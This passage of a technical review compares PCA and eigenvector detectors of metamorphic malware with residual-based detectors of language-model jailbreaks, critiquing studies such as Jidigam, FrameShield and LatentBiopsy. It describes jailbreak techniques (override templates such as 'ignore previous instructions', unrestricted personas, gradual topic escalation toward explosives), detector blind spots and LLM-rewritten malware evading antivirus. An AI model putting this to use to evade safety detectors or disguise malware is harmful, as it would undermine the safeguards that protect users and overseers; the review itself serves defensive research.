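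Hidden Markov models give nearly the opposite results, detecting NGVCK easily and failing on padded MWOR. Different scores miss different malware, and *Support Vector Machines and Metamorphic Malware Detection* (Singh, 2015) obtained more robust results by combining several of them.

### Why a second vector made things worse

Adding a second vector reduced the AUROC for G2 from 0.988 to 0.701, and for MWOR at a padding ratio of 1.0 from nearly 1 to 0.790. Jidigam attributes this to noise and concludes that one vector is best when the first singular value is much larger than the rest. For NGVCK, however, the average AUROC rose slightly, from 0.914 to 0.916. Jidigam reports a drop there too, but it appears only in a comparison with the best of the five one-vector runs, which reached 0.946.

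Noise is probably only part of the explanation. Once the first vector has accounted for the average file, the second tends to point in the direction in which the family varies most. In the four-byte example, that direction is (0, −1, 0, 1). Adding the second vector puts the first two variants, which had identical weights before, 2.83 apart. The half-length file's distance from the nearest variant only rises from 4.14 to 4.20. Because the family spreads out while the half-length file gets barely any further away, there is less room for a threshold between them.

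A distance scaled by the family's own spread would reduce the problem, and Jidigam suggests trying Mahalanobis distance in future work.

In these experiments, the second and third dimensions mostly hurt detection, though one might expect them to help if a subspace of several dimensions described the family well. The dimension that worked was approximately the average file. The results show that variants of one program can have similar weighted sums of bytes, but not that the variants lie close to a low-dimensional linear subspace, because nobody measured their distance from it.

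### How far the tests can be trusted

The benign test sets were small. Jidigam compared MWOR with 20 Ubuntu programs, and the two Windows families with 30 programs from Cygwin, a collection of Linux-style tools for Windows. Even if a detector flags none of 20 benign programs, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). With 30 programs, the limit is about 10%. Repeating the experiment five times doesn't lower these limits, because Jidigam reshuffled only the malware and reused the same benign files.

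The AUROCs also look more precise than the number of files allows. Each run has at most 140 malware files and 20 benign files, which gives at most 2,800 pairs per run and 14,000 over five runs. A single wrongly ranked pair would reduce the average to 0.99993. The reported average of 0.99998 is between that and a perfect 1, which should be impossible with one score per file. Jidigam probably counted the distance from each test file to every training file as a separate score. The AUROC would then describe how individual distances rank, which isn't quite the same as how often the detector would be right about a file. Jidigam does not specify how to combine a file's many distances into one verdict.

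File length may also have affected the scores. Benign programs of the same size as the malware were hard to find, so Jidigam chose programs with more code than the longest training variant and cut off the end. Each benign column is therefore filled with code, while a malware column ends in zeros unless it holds the longest variant. The effect on the score could be small, since the average file is also close to zero near the end, where few variants have any bytes. But the zeros could also account for some of the separation, especially in a family whose variants differ a lot in size. Jidigam could easily have checked how well file length alone distinguished the two groups, or tested malware and benign programs of matching lengths, but reports neither.

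MWOR's padding was dead code from 20 benign Linux files, and the benign test set also has 20 Linux files, which may be the same ones. If they are, the test was unusually hard in one respect, because the worms contained pieces of the programs that the detector had to tell them apart from. The AUROC of 0.983 at the highest padding ratio would then be more impressive. Whether or not the files were the same, the test was easy in another respect, because every worm's padding came from the same small pool. The training and test worms therefore had dead code in common as well as the worm itself. An attacker who used fresh padding for each copy would remove the shared dead code.

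Kuriakose and Vinod give a reason to doubt that these families were hard to detect. They used 868 samples of NGVCK and the MWOR worm, supplied by Stamp, and 1,218 benign programs such as games, web browsers and Windows system files. They counted pairs of adjacent opcodes, ranked the pairs by how well they separated malware from benign programs, and trained standard classifiers on about half of the files. With several of the ranking methods, the classifiers needed only the ten best pairs to reach 100% accuracy on the remaining files. They concluded that the metamorphism of both families is weak.

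Their classifier may have learned partly to recognise the platform, because MWOR runs on Linux and the benign programs ran on Windows. It was also trained on both malware and benign programs, which is an easier task than Jidigam's. Still, if ten opcode pairs can identify NGVCK, its variants have a good deal in common, even though Wong found them only about 10% similar. This supports the premise that disguised variants keep a shared structure, at least for these two families. It also makes success on them a poor guide to how an eigenvector score would perform against an engine that disguises its variants better.

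### What happened with programs that do different things

Jidigam also tested whether the score could distinguish programs built with one compiler (the software that translates source code into machine code) from programs built with another. The reference set contained programs from a single compiler instead of a malware family. The compilers were Turbo C and MinGW on Windows, and GCC and Clang on Linux. The AUROCs ranged from 0.498 to 0.750 across all pairings and numbers of vectors. With one vector, a reference set of Clang programs gave 0.507 against GCC programs, barely better than guessing.

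Jidigam's explanation is that the programs in each reference set did different things, whereas the variants of a virus all do the same thing. This seems plausible because, although a shared compiler leaves common patterns in the code, the score depends on which bytes appear at which positions, and programs with different purposes need not match in that respect. The score seems to require a reference set of altered copies of a single program.

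The compiler results are also weak evidence that the score did not separate Cygwin programs from viruses merely because different tools had produced them. If differences between tools were that easy to detect, the compiler experiment should have gone better.

*Hunting for Pirated Software Using Metamorphic Analysis* (2014), a related study, applied various malware-detection techniques to modified pirated programs. The code had to change substantially before the techniques stopped distinguishing it reliably.

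Jidigam, Austin and Stamp returned to the eigenvector score in 2015. They confirm in a note that a single singular value generally gave the best results on malware. They also outline a strategy for defeating the score, so even its developers did not regard it as secure against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Code rewritten by language models

The engines behind MWOR, NGVCK and G2 apply a fixed list of tricks. A language model can restructure a program much more freely, so its variants should be a harder test of whether a common structure remains. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025), a survey, describes a prototype by Zimmerman and Zollikofer in which a language model rewrites the malware's source code each time it replicates. The survey also describes MetamorphASM, a benchmark by Mohseni and colleagues of 328,200 samples of disguised assembly code. Its disguises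 are mostly familiar, such as dead code and substituted registers, and its evaluation used information-theoretic measures and human review.

*LLMalMorph* (2025) tested malware rewritten by a language model against antivirus engines. Its system used Codestral, a fairly small model with 22 billion parameters, to rewrite the source code one function at a time, following one of six strategies such as optimising the code or making it more reusable. The engines detected the original Conti ransomware at a rate of about 65%. Most of its variants stayed near that rate, but a few fell far below it. For Predator, the average detection rate hardly changed. For another sample, most variants had rates between 50% and 58%, but the optimisation strategy lowered the rate to 34.5% after the model had rewritten three functions.

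A conventional engine, PyMetaEngine, had much less effect on a classifier in *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026). The classifier used EMBER features, a standard set of measurements that summarise a Windows program, such as its file structure and the system functions it calls. It still detected 99.80% of the malware after PyMetaEngine had rewritten it. The paper nevertheless concludes that metamorphic transformations significantly degrade this classifier, based on a second test that also added random noise to the features. Since the rewriting alone had almost no effect, the noise seems to have caused most of the damage. The test included no benign files, so it gives no false-positive rate.

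These experiments used antivirus engines and feature-based classifiers, not eigenvector scores, so it remains unclear how well Jidigam's method would detect code that a language model has rewritten. It may do poorly, because its score depends on the values and positions of bytes, and a model that restructures the source code can change the program's length, its instructions and their order at once.

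## Where the analogy changes: the class being modelled and what the disguise preserves

The detectors in the malware studies flagged files close to their reference set, whereas a jailbreak detector fitted to ordinary prompts flags prompts far from those it was fitted to. This reversal changes both the mistakes the detector makes and the amount of variety the subspace has to describe.

### Modelling attacks or modelling ordinary use

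There are four combinations of reference set and score.

| Reference set | Low score (close to the reference) | High score (far from the reference) |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious family | The detector flags the input. If it is wrong, a harmless input happened to resemble the family. | The detector passes the input. If it is wrong, the attack belongs to a new family or has drifted too far from its own. |
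| Benign inputs | The detector passes the input. If it is wrong, an attack resembled ordinary use. | The detector flags the input. If it is wrong, a harmless input was merely unusual. |

A flag from a malicious-reference detector indicates which family the file resembles, while one from a benign-reference detector indicates only that the input is unlike the benign examples. However, a benign-reference detector has some chance of catching new kinds of attack, which a detector fitted to one known family would mostly miss.

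The mistakes also need different repairs. If a malicious-reference detector misses a new family, an analyst can collect samples of that family and add a second subspace fitted to them. If a benign-reference detector flags too many harmless prompts, the analyst can add such prompts to the reference set and keep more components. But each added component shrinks the residual of almost every input, including attacks.

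The variety of benign prompts is probably the bigger problem. A virus family consists of altered copies of one program, whereas benign prompts include recipes, contract questions and requests to fix a spreadsheet. That makes them more like Jidigam's compiler sets, which contained programs that did different things. The eigenvector score separated those sets poorly. The comparison is loose, since activations may represent prompts much better than raw bytes represent programs. Still, the malware results give no reason to expect a small subspace to describe a class this varied.

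A designer could instead fit the subspace to known jailbreaks, as the malware studies did with viruses. *TERM* (2026) suggests that this would also be difficult. It plots jailbreak activations from the 12th layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, alongside four sets of benign prompts. In each plot, the jailbreak families are spread over several regions and overlap with the benign prompts. *TERM* treats the plots as qualitative only. They use t-SNE, a method designed to keep near neighbours together, which can distort larger distances. If the plots are roughly right, jailbreaks form many families rather than a single class.

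### Network traffic as a precedent

The closest precedent for fitting PCA to normal data comes from network monitoring. Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2004), in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*, looked for sudden changes in traffic on two large networks: Sprint's European network and Abilene, which mainly served American universities. They used two separate weeks of data from Sprint and one from Abilene. Each vector recorded the amount of traffic on every link in the network (41 or 49 links, depending on the network) over ten minutes, so a week gave 1,008 vectors.

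Three or four components accounted for most of the variance in traffic, and the leading ones followed its daily rise and fall. Lakhina and colleagues kept four components and raised an alarm when the squared residual exceeded a threshold. They calculated the threshold with Jackson and Mudholkar's formula, set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Lakhina and colleagues had no definitive list of anomalies to test against, so they modelled the traffic between each pair of entry and exit points with two standard smoothing methods and counted large departures from the smooth curve as real anomalies. Against the first method, the residual detected 21 of 26 large anomalies and raised 11 false alarms in 2,998 normal intervals. Against the second, it detected 9 of 12 and raised 23 false alarms in 3,012. These false-positive rates, about 0.4% and 0.8%, were several times the intended 0.1%. However,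 they inspected the false alarms and concluded that most were anomalies whose size the smoothing methods had underestimated.

This is a respectable result, and the method uses the residual itself, unlike Jidigam's score. But traffic may suit the method better than prompts do. People use networks by day and sleep at night, so the traffic on many links rises and falls together, and a few components can describe it. Prompts share a language and a chat format, which may well produce some dominant components, but it is hard to think of anything that would give their subject matter such a simple structure.

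Even network traffic can't always be summarised by a few components. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, divided Abilene's traffic more finely, by individual input link, and needed at least 95 components to capture 90% of the variance. On Geant, a European research network, they varied the number of components between two and six. Their "false-positive rate", which seems to be the share of alarms that were false, ranged from 3.1% to 15.8%.

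The purpose of the alarm also differs. Lakhina and colleagues did not distinguish malicious anomalies from accidental ones, such as a misconfigured router. A network operator wants to know about both, because either can cause congestion. For a jailbreak detector, flagging a harmless but unusual prompt is a false alarm. Ringberg and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem, since PCA often flagged changes in very small traffic flows. They counted these as false positives because operators would not care about them.

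Lakhina and colleagues also give a condition under which the residual is certain to detect an anomaly. Suppose the anomaly adds a shift of size f in a direction θ of length 1. Let θ̃ be the part of θ that lies outside the principal subspace, and let δ be the greatest residual length that the detector treats as normal. Then detection is certain if

f > 2δ/‖θ̃‖

To see why, suppose the input had a normal residual, of length at most δ, before the shift. The shift adds a vector whose length, f‖θ̃‖, is more than 2δ. Even if this vector and the original residual point in opposite directions, the new residual is longer than δ.

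If θ lies wholly inside the subspace, ‖θ̃‖ is zero and no shift along θ changes the residual. If 90% of its squared length lies inside, ‖θ̃‖ is √0.1, or about 0.32, and the guarantee requires a shift about 3.2 times as large as for a direction entirely outside. Lakhina and colleagues thought perfect alignment very unlikely for traffic, but they expected anomalies to be harder to detect in flows that normally vary a lot, because PCA tilts the subspace towards those flows. By the same reasoning, a benign-reference detector will be weakest against jailbreaks that shift the activation in directions along which ordinary prompts already vary.

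### What a rewriting engine preserves

The first premise of the analogy was that disguised variants share a structure that the disguise does not remove. This is reasonable to believe for malware, because the engine has to preserve what the program does and rewrites it using a limited set of rules.

*Metamorphic authorship recognition using Markov models* (Chouchane, Walenstein and Lakhotia, 2008) proposed treating the engine as an author with recognisable habits. If an engine replaces instructions according to a fixed, finite list of rules, each with a fixed probability, the instruction counts of later generations are statistically predictable.

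The virus W32.Evol can replace one instruction that writes a value to memory (a "mov") with four: save a register ("push"), put the value in it ("mov"), copy the value to memory ("mov") and restore the register ("pop"). Suppose a program has 100 such instructions and the virus's engine rewrites each with a probability of 0.2. On average, the next generation will contain 20 more of each of "push", "mov" and "pop", with a standard deviation of 4. Chouchane and colleagues did not test their method on real malware, and they warned that the full calculation may be too large to do exactly. But the example shows why an engine with fixed rules tends to leave statistical traces.

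Code normalisation uses the rules more directly, by undoing them. If every variant came from the same program, reversing the rewrites should turn them all back into one standard form, which an ordinary signature can match. Walenstein, Mathur and colleagues (2006) explain in *Normalizing Metamorphic Malware Using Term Rewriting* why simply running the rules backwards can fail. Two rules may produce the same short sequence of instructions. Reversing the wrong one could delete an instruction the program needs, and reversing the rules in different orders could lead to different programs.

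Their solution has two steps:

1. Turn each rule round, where necessary, so that it replaces longer code with shorter code. (A fixed ordering settles ties.) The rewriting must then eventually stop.
2. Wherever two rules conflict, add a further rule that brings the two results back together, until every order of application leads to the same program.

The second step may never finish, so Walenstein and colleagues also tried normalising variants without it. They extracted W32.Evol's rules by reading its code and applied the 55 reversed rules to 26 variants from six generations. They estimated that the virus could produce at least 10⁶⁸⁶ variants in the second generation alone. The sixth-generation variants were nearly four times as long as the original. Even with the conflicts unresolved, the normalised variants were on average more than 98% identical to the normalised original. After they added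 the missing rules by hand, all 26 variants reduced to exactly the same 2,166 lines.

The variants were identical once the rules had been reversed, which is much stronger evidence of shared structure than any similarity score provides. It also shows that one of the first two premises can hold without the other. Reversing a list of rewrites is a different operation from projecting onto a plane, so the match does not mean that the variants' bytes or opcodes lay near a flat subspace. Walenstein and colleagues acknowledged that someone has to know the engine's rules to use the method, but argued that this was tolerable because new engines appeared slowly and malware authors tended to reuse them.

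### What a jailbreak preserves

Some jailbreaks follow known rules. If an attacker writes a request in a standard code, a filter can decode it before checking it, much as a normaliser would. Fluent reframing has no comparable list of known rules, because a person can invent a new story around a request in a minute and does not have to publish the method.

A jailbreak's disguise also has to preserve less than a virus's. Variants of a virus have the same effect when a processor runs them, but jailbreaks with the same goal may produce very different answers, as long as each is useful to the attacker.

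A small test on Llama-2-7B-chat, an older model from Meta, suggests that jailbreaks with a recognisable formula may be easier to stop. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tried 30 attacks. Sixteen used familiar templates, such as telling the model to ignore previous instructions or adopt an unrestricted persona, and all 16 failed. Four attacks succeeded, and each moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one, such as from cooking to chemistry to explosives. Four successes on one model are weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that developers can train models against fixed formulas, which leaves attackers with less predictable methods.

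Jailbreaks of the same type may still change the model's activations in similar ways. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) computed the difference between activations for harmful requests with and without a jailbreak, then applied PCA to these differences. They clustered by jailbreak type, even for jailbreaks that used strings found by automated search, which were unreadable and different for each request.

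These clusters are less like virus families than they first appear. Subtracting the two activations removes much of what they have in common, including the request itself, so the clusters mainly describe the disguise. Each cluster groups different requests under one type of disguise, whereas a virus family groups different disguises of one program. A detector fitted to one cluster might recognise more jailbreaks of that type, but there is no clear reason why it should recognise a new type.

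### The argument from recoverable meaning

There is one constraint that a jailbreak writer cannot escape by choosing different words, which is that the model has to understand the request well enough to answer it. This suggests an argument for using activations even though the wording has no fixed rules:

1. A jailbreak succeeds only if the model's answer serves the attacker's goal.
2. To give such an answer, the model has to work out what the prompt is asking for.
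3. It does this through its activations, so they must contain information about the request, however the attacker words it.
4. A residual detector can pick up this information.

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for the third step. They trained linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's activations, to recognise harmful exchanges about subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. They also fine-tuned models to use character-level ciphers and applied the original models' probes to these fine-tuned models without retraining the probes. The probes still reached an AUROC of up to 0.9885.

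This suggests that a model that has learned a cipher represents the harmful content in much the same way as before, even though the text looks different. However, He and colleagues designed the probes to score whole exchanges, including the model's reply, so the result may not carry over fully to prompts alone. The probes also learned from labelled harmful examples, which a one-class detector is not trained on.

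The argument also establishes less than it seems to. The model has to infer the task, but not that the task is harmful. When Gemini explained how to exploit a system for a supposed competition, it presumably represented the technical question quite accurately. The request was dangerous because of who was asking and why, and an honest contestant could have sent the same words. Identical prompts produce identical activations, so no detector that reads only the activations can tell them apart.

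Even when the prompt reveals a harmful goal, step 4 tacitly assumes that this information is present at the layer and token the detector reads, in a form a linear method can use, and at least partly outside the principal subspace.

### Layer, token and linear form

Several studies find that harmfulness can be detected from a model's activations partway through the network. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, used labelled prompts to find the direction at each layer that best separated harmful prompts from safe ones. They measured how closely the last token's activation aligned with that direction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the alignment was near zero for harmful prompts until about layer 8 and then rose steadily. For benign prompts, it stayed near zero or fluctuated.

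The starting point was around layer 7 for jailbreaks, though, and around layer 19 for social stereotypes, so a detector that reads a single early layer could catch one kind of harm and miss the other.

Later layers are not always better for detection. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) converted intermediate activations into provisional next-token predictions and measured how the uncertainty of these predictions changed over the prompt. In models from three families, this trend separated harmful prompts from benign ones best at roughly 50% to 85% of the way through the network, and less well at the final layer. For one version of the score, the average AUROC on Gemma-7b fell from 0.796 to 0.458. The two studies measure different things, so they do not strictly conflict, but together they make it hard to choose a layer in advance, and a one-class detector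 has no attack examples for comparing layers.

Nikolenko and colleagues also found that their score depended heavily on the benign prompts used for comparison. On Llama-3.1-8B, another version of the score had an average AUROC of 0.941 against two ordinary benign sets. Against harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the average fell to 0.348, so the score usually ranked the harmless prompt as more suspicious than the harmful one. Most of the harmful prompts in these tests were plain requests rather than jailbreaks. The score is not a PCA residual, but a PCA residual also depends on its reference set.

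The last token in the prompt is a convenient choice for PCA and often works. *SafeDepth* (2026) trained a linear probe on the final input token at each layer and reached an AUROC of 0.946 for harmfulness at layer 16. Longer texts may be harder. He et al. worked with weapons-related exchanges that averaged about 3,000 tokens. They averaged their probe's output over sliding windows of 16 tokens and required several windows to support a verdict.

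He and colleagues also found that probes did consistently better on the adjustments that a layer computes than on the residual stream. This is a little discouraging for a test that reads the residual stream, though the difference might be smaller for a different detector.

The assumption about linear form has the best support, because all the probes above, and Mohammad and Bayazıt's directions, are linear. However, their success shows only that some direction separates harmful prompts from benign ones. Each method found its direction using labelled examples of both kinds, whereas PCA on benign prompts has no harmful examples to work from.

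### Inside or outside the subspace

A direction that a probe can read may lie in the principal components that PCA keeps or in the residual. *NeuroBreak* (2025), a tool for visualising jailbreaks, similarly notes that PCA preserves overall variance, so a two-dimensional plot may not show structure relevant to safety. The tool therefore also offers a plot whose horizontal axis is a harmfulness direction learned from labels and whose vertical axis is the first principal component of what remains after removing that direction.

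A residual detector discards the leading components, so it can detect a harmful shift only if part of the shift falls outside them. Suppose a jailbreak adds a shift of size f along θ to an otherwise ordinary activation, and let θ̃ be the part of θ outside the leading components. If the shift is unrelated to the activation's existing residual, it raises the average residual score by f²‖θ̃‖². When θ̃ is small, a large shift could be easy for a probe to detect but add almost nothing to the residual score.

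Some evidence suggests that harmfulness can be a leading component. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) fitted PCA to a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. In several Llama models, the first two components separated the two groups well. A residual detector fitted to the same mixture would discard those two components.

A subspace fitted to harmless prompts alone could be quite different. If harmless prompts hardly vary along the harmfulness direction, PCA will probably leave most of that direction outside the subspace, and the residual will be sensitive to it. But ordinary users ask about poisons, burglary and computer security for reasons such as homework or crime fiction. If the reference set contains many such prompts, the subspace may include much of the direction. Removing those prompts would make the residual more sensitive to harmful requests, but also to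 harmless questions on the same subjects.

### Three layers of Llama-2

Wagle and colleagues also plotted how the activations of successful jailbreaks change from layer to layer. They projected activations from layers 5, 10 and 15 of the 32-layer Llama-2-7B-chat onto two principal components. The plots show 150 prompts from each of four categories: harmful requests, harmless requests, successful jailbreaks, and what the paper calls vanilla pre-attack states.

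At layer 5, the harmful and harmless requests form distinct but overlapping groups, and the successful jailbreaks lie between them. At layer 10, the jailbreaks have moved towards the harmful requests, and by layer 15 they lie among them. Wagle and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks gradually steer the model from a safe region to an unsafe one.

Another reading, that the model gradually decodes the request, seems at least as natural. This would fit the argument from recoverable meaning, and would also mean that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *SafeDepth* reports a similar result, in which 62 of 200 harmful prompts already had a positive danger score at layer 20 but still led to a harmful answer.

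The plots are weak evidence for either reading, partly because their contents are unclear. Wagle and colleagues do not say which token they used or where the 150 successful jailbreaks came from. Their main test produced only four successes, and a larger test of 500 attacks produced 42. They also write that some of the jailbreaks near the harmless group at later layers failed to reach the harmful region, and connect this with the model resisting 86.7% of attacks. This is puzzling because the plot is supposed to show only successful jailbreaks.

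Even the label "successful" is uncertain. In one of the four successes in the main test, the model begins by describing itself as a responsible and ethical AI, which sounds like the start of a refusal. According to a footnote, the experiment generated only ten tokens, and longer answers went on to give technical content.

The plots have a more basic limitation. Six hundred prompts can vary in as many as 599 directions, and each plot shows only two. Wagle and colleagues do not report how much of the variance those two account for. Jailbreaks that lie among the harmful requests in a plot could be far from them in the full space, just as a non-face image can have the same coordinates as a portrait. The axes probably also differ between layers, because PCA finds new components for each set of activations. If so, a group that changes position in the plots from one layer to the next has not necessarily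 moved in any fixed direction.

The prompts' topics could also explain some of the pattern. In the main test, the harmless prompts were about things like cakes and photosynthesis, while the attacks mentioned explosives and hacking. If the plotted prompts were like these, the groups at layer 15 may reflect what the prompts are about rather than whether they are harmful. Including harmless questions about explosives would have helped to separate the two explanations.

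Taken at face value, the layer-15 plot supports choosing a reference set the way the malware studies do. If jailbreaks end up among plain harmful requests, a detector could use those requests as the reference set and treat closeness to them as the warning sign. The plot does not show whether jailbreaks would have a large residual under a subspace fitted to harmless prompts, because a two-component plot omits the residual. Wagle and colleagues report no test of this, though they could have run one on the activations they already had by fitting PCA to some of the harmless requests and comparing the residuals of the rest with those of the jailbreaks at each layer.

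## Residual tests on language-model activations

Nobody appears to have published the simplest version of the residual test for either fluent jailbreaks or strings found by automated search. This test would fit PCA to a model's activations on harmless prompts and compare the residuals of jailbreaks with those of new harmless prompts. Two detectors come close. FrameShield, from Farzam and colleagues, computes a PCA residual, but on vectors that a trained network extracts from the activations. LatentBiopsy, from Llorente-Saguer, uses the activations themselves, but its score is an angle, not a residual.

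### Separating the goal from the framing

Farzam and colleagues treat a prompt as a combination of a goal (what the user wants) and a framing (how the prompt presents it). They want to catch fluent reframing by looking for unusual framings, whatever the goal, so they first need to split each activation into a goal part and a framing part.

A network called ReDAct learns to make this split from GoalFrameBench, a collection of prompts built for the purpose. The harmful starting prompts came from PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies. Farzam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write variants of each prompt, some with the same goal in a new framing and others with a new goal in the same framing. They did this for harmless goals too. One harmful prompt asks for a guide to cheating in online exams, presented as research for a film script. A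 harmless counterpart uses much the same story to ask how to protect creative work from piracy. With the bare goals added, the collection has 6,269 prompts, which form about 87,000 pairs that share a goal and 89,000 that share a framing.

ReDAct reads the activation Φ from one layer of a language model and outputs a goal vector v_g and a framing vector v_f. Its training has three main aims:

1. Prompts with the same goal should have similar goal vectors, and prompts with different goals should have dissimilar ones. The same applies to framings.
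2. The goal and framing vectors of a prompt should overlap as little as possible, so the training penalises (v_g · v_f)².
3. A second network should be able to rebuild Φ from the two vectors together, so the training also penalises the squared error of this reconstruction.

The language model itself does not change. Training ReDAct on one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about four hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

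The separation is only partial. On Llama-3-8B, goal identity explains 37% of the variance in the goal vectors, and framing identity explains 18%. In the framing vectors, framing identity explains 22% and goal identity explains 18%. Farzam and colleagues do not aim for complete separation. They argue that some overlap is unavoidable because not every goal makes sense in every framing, and that removing too much of it could discard information useful for detection. Because of this overlap, a detector that uses the framing vectors also receives information about the goal.

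### FrameShield's score and results

FrameShield applies the whitened residual to the framing vectors. The reference set is about 1,200 harmless prompts from GoalFrameBench, and the principal subspace captures 80% of their variance. FrameShield flags a prompt if its score exceeds the 95th percentile expected for harmless prompts, so it should flag about 5% of them by mistake.

FrameShield has two versions. FrameShield-Last reads the model's final layer. FrameShield-Crit chooses a layer from the second half of the network, using 125 harmless and 125 harmful prompts. For each layer, it divides the difference between the two groups' average scores by the spread of the scores, then picks the layer with the largest result.

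Farzam and colleagues compared both versions with JBShield, an earlier detector that looks for particular concepts in the activations. The table gives accuracy and then F1. F1 is 2C / (2C + E), where C is the number of jailbreaks caught and E is the total number of errors the detector made. Harmless prompts that the detector correctly passes don't count toward F1.

| Model | JBShield | FrameShield-Last | FrameShield-Crit |
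|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.79 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
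| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.89 / 0.87 |

FrameShield-Crit has higher accuracy than JBShield on all eight models, though by only 0.01 on Llama3-8B. Its F1 is lower on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. FrameShield-Last has higher accuracy than JBShield on seven models but does much worse on Llama2-7B. Choosing a layer did not help on Llama3-8B or Mistral-7B, which Farzam and colleagues attribute to ReDAct failing to train properly on some of those models' layers.

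A second comparison used the original PAIR jailbreaks. FrameShield-Last had higher accuracy than JBShield on six of the eight models, but a higher F1 on only one, Qwen2-0.5B. The two tied on Llama3-8B, and JBShield had the higher F1 on the other six. On Mistral-7B, FrameShield-Last had an accuracy of 0.92 but an F1 of 0.64. An F1 below two thirds means that a detector's errors outnumber the jailbreaks it caught. The accuracy was still high, probably because most of the test prompts were harmless.

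### The false alarms implied by the scores

Farzam and colleagues do not report false-positive rates, but accuracy and F1 together nearly determine them. Let h be the share of all test prompts that are jailbreaks the detector caught, and let e be the share it got wrong, which is 1 minus the accuracy. Then F1 = 2h/(2h + e), so

h = F1 × e / (2 × (1 − F1))

For FrameShield-Last on Llama2-7B, correctly flagged jailbreaks made up 0.70 × 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.49 of the test set. The detector classified 58% of the prompts correctly, so only about 9% of the test set were harmless prompts that it correctly passed. If half the test set was harmless, which fits the figures in the table, the detector flagged about four out of five harmless prompts. The same calculation gives a false-positive rate of roughly 65% on Vicuna-7B and Qwen2-0.5B, but below 10% on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B.

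A threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts therefore seems to have flagged from a few per cent to about 80% of them, depending on the model. This is surprising, because the reference set came from the same collection as the test prompts.

One possible cause is the limited reference set, because whitening gives too much weight to directions in which the 1,200 reference prompts happen to vary little. The squared Mahalanobis distance has the same problem, and for Gaussian data the effect can be calculated exactly. With 1,200 reference vectors, a chi-squared threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless examples would flag about 17% of new ones if the vectors had 100 entries each, and about 95% if they had 300. Farzam and colleagues do not state the length of their framing vectors, so this may not be the main cause, but they note that length noticeably affects detection and that anomalies are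 harder to detect with longer vectors.

### Why FrameShield is not a test of raw activations

FrameShield's final step is a one-class test because it estimates the mean, covariance and components from harmless prompts alone. But ReDAct, which produces the vectors being scored, was trained to place different framings far apart, on a collection in which a large share of the prompts had harmful goals or came from jailbreaks. It may therefore have moved jailbreaks away from harmless prompts before PCA. FrameShield-Crit also uses harmful prompts to choose its layer. Farzam and colleagues do not report the same residual on the original activations, a comparison that would have shown how much ReDAct contributes.

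It is also unclear whether FrameShield detects unusual framings. GoalFrameBench is designed to use the same kinds of story for harmless and harmful goals, so a detector that used only the story would have trouble distinguishing the two. Some of FrameShield's success may come from information about goals that remains in the framing vectors.

A test with new goals is consistent with this. Farzam and colleagues fitted the harmless reference set on some categories of goal and tested FrameShield on others, which should have made little difference if the framing vectors contained nothing about the goal. They describe the gap as relatively small in most cases, and the accuracy of FrameShield-Crit rose on three models. However, it fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.89 to 0.75 on Qwen3-4B and from 0.81 to 0.59 on Vicuna-13B. FrameShield-Crit had its best results in the main comparison on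 the two Qwen models.

### An angle measured on raw activations

LatentBiopsy needs no trained encoder. Llorente-Saguer ran 200 ordinary prompts through a model, took the activation at each prompt's last token, and found the first principal component. The detector measures the angle θ between a new prompt's activation and this component. It then compares θ with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the angles for the 200 ordinary prompts. The score is the negative log-likelihood of θ under a Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation, which ranks prompts in the same order as

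((θ − μ)/σ)²

An angle that is unusually small therefore counts as much as one that is unusually large.

The ordinary prompts came from Alpaca-Cleaned, a collection of everyday instructions. Llorente-Saguer tested the detector on 520 more of these, 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, and 250 prompts from XSTest that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. The tests used two very small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, in three variants each: the base model before any safety training, the version trained to follow instructions, and an "abliterated" version, modified so that it can no longer refuse.

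| Model | AUROC against ordinary prompts | Change with more components |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 base | 0.964 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3.5 instruction-tuned | 0.950 | −0.049 |
| Qwen3.5 abliterated | 0.952 | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5 base | 0.959 | −0.041 |
| Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned | 0.942 | −0.063 |
| Qwen2.5 abliterated | 0.937 | −0.037 |

All six variants had an AUROC of 1.000 against XSTest. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful requests would have flagged 7% to 13% of ordinary prompts, based on the reported precision.

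The last column compares the one-component score with the best version that used two, three or four components. Those versions measured an angle to each component and fitted a joint distribution to the angles. They did worse on every variant, much as Jidigam's score generally did when it used a second singular vector. In another test, Llorente-Saguer varied the number of leading dimensions the detector could use. Performance was best with ten and declined steadily as more were added. Both tests suggest that the useful information was in the directions where ordinary prompts vary most, which a residual test removes, though neither test measured a residual.

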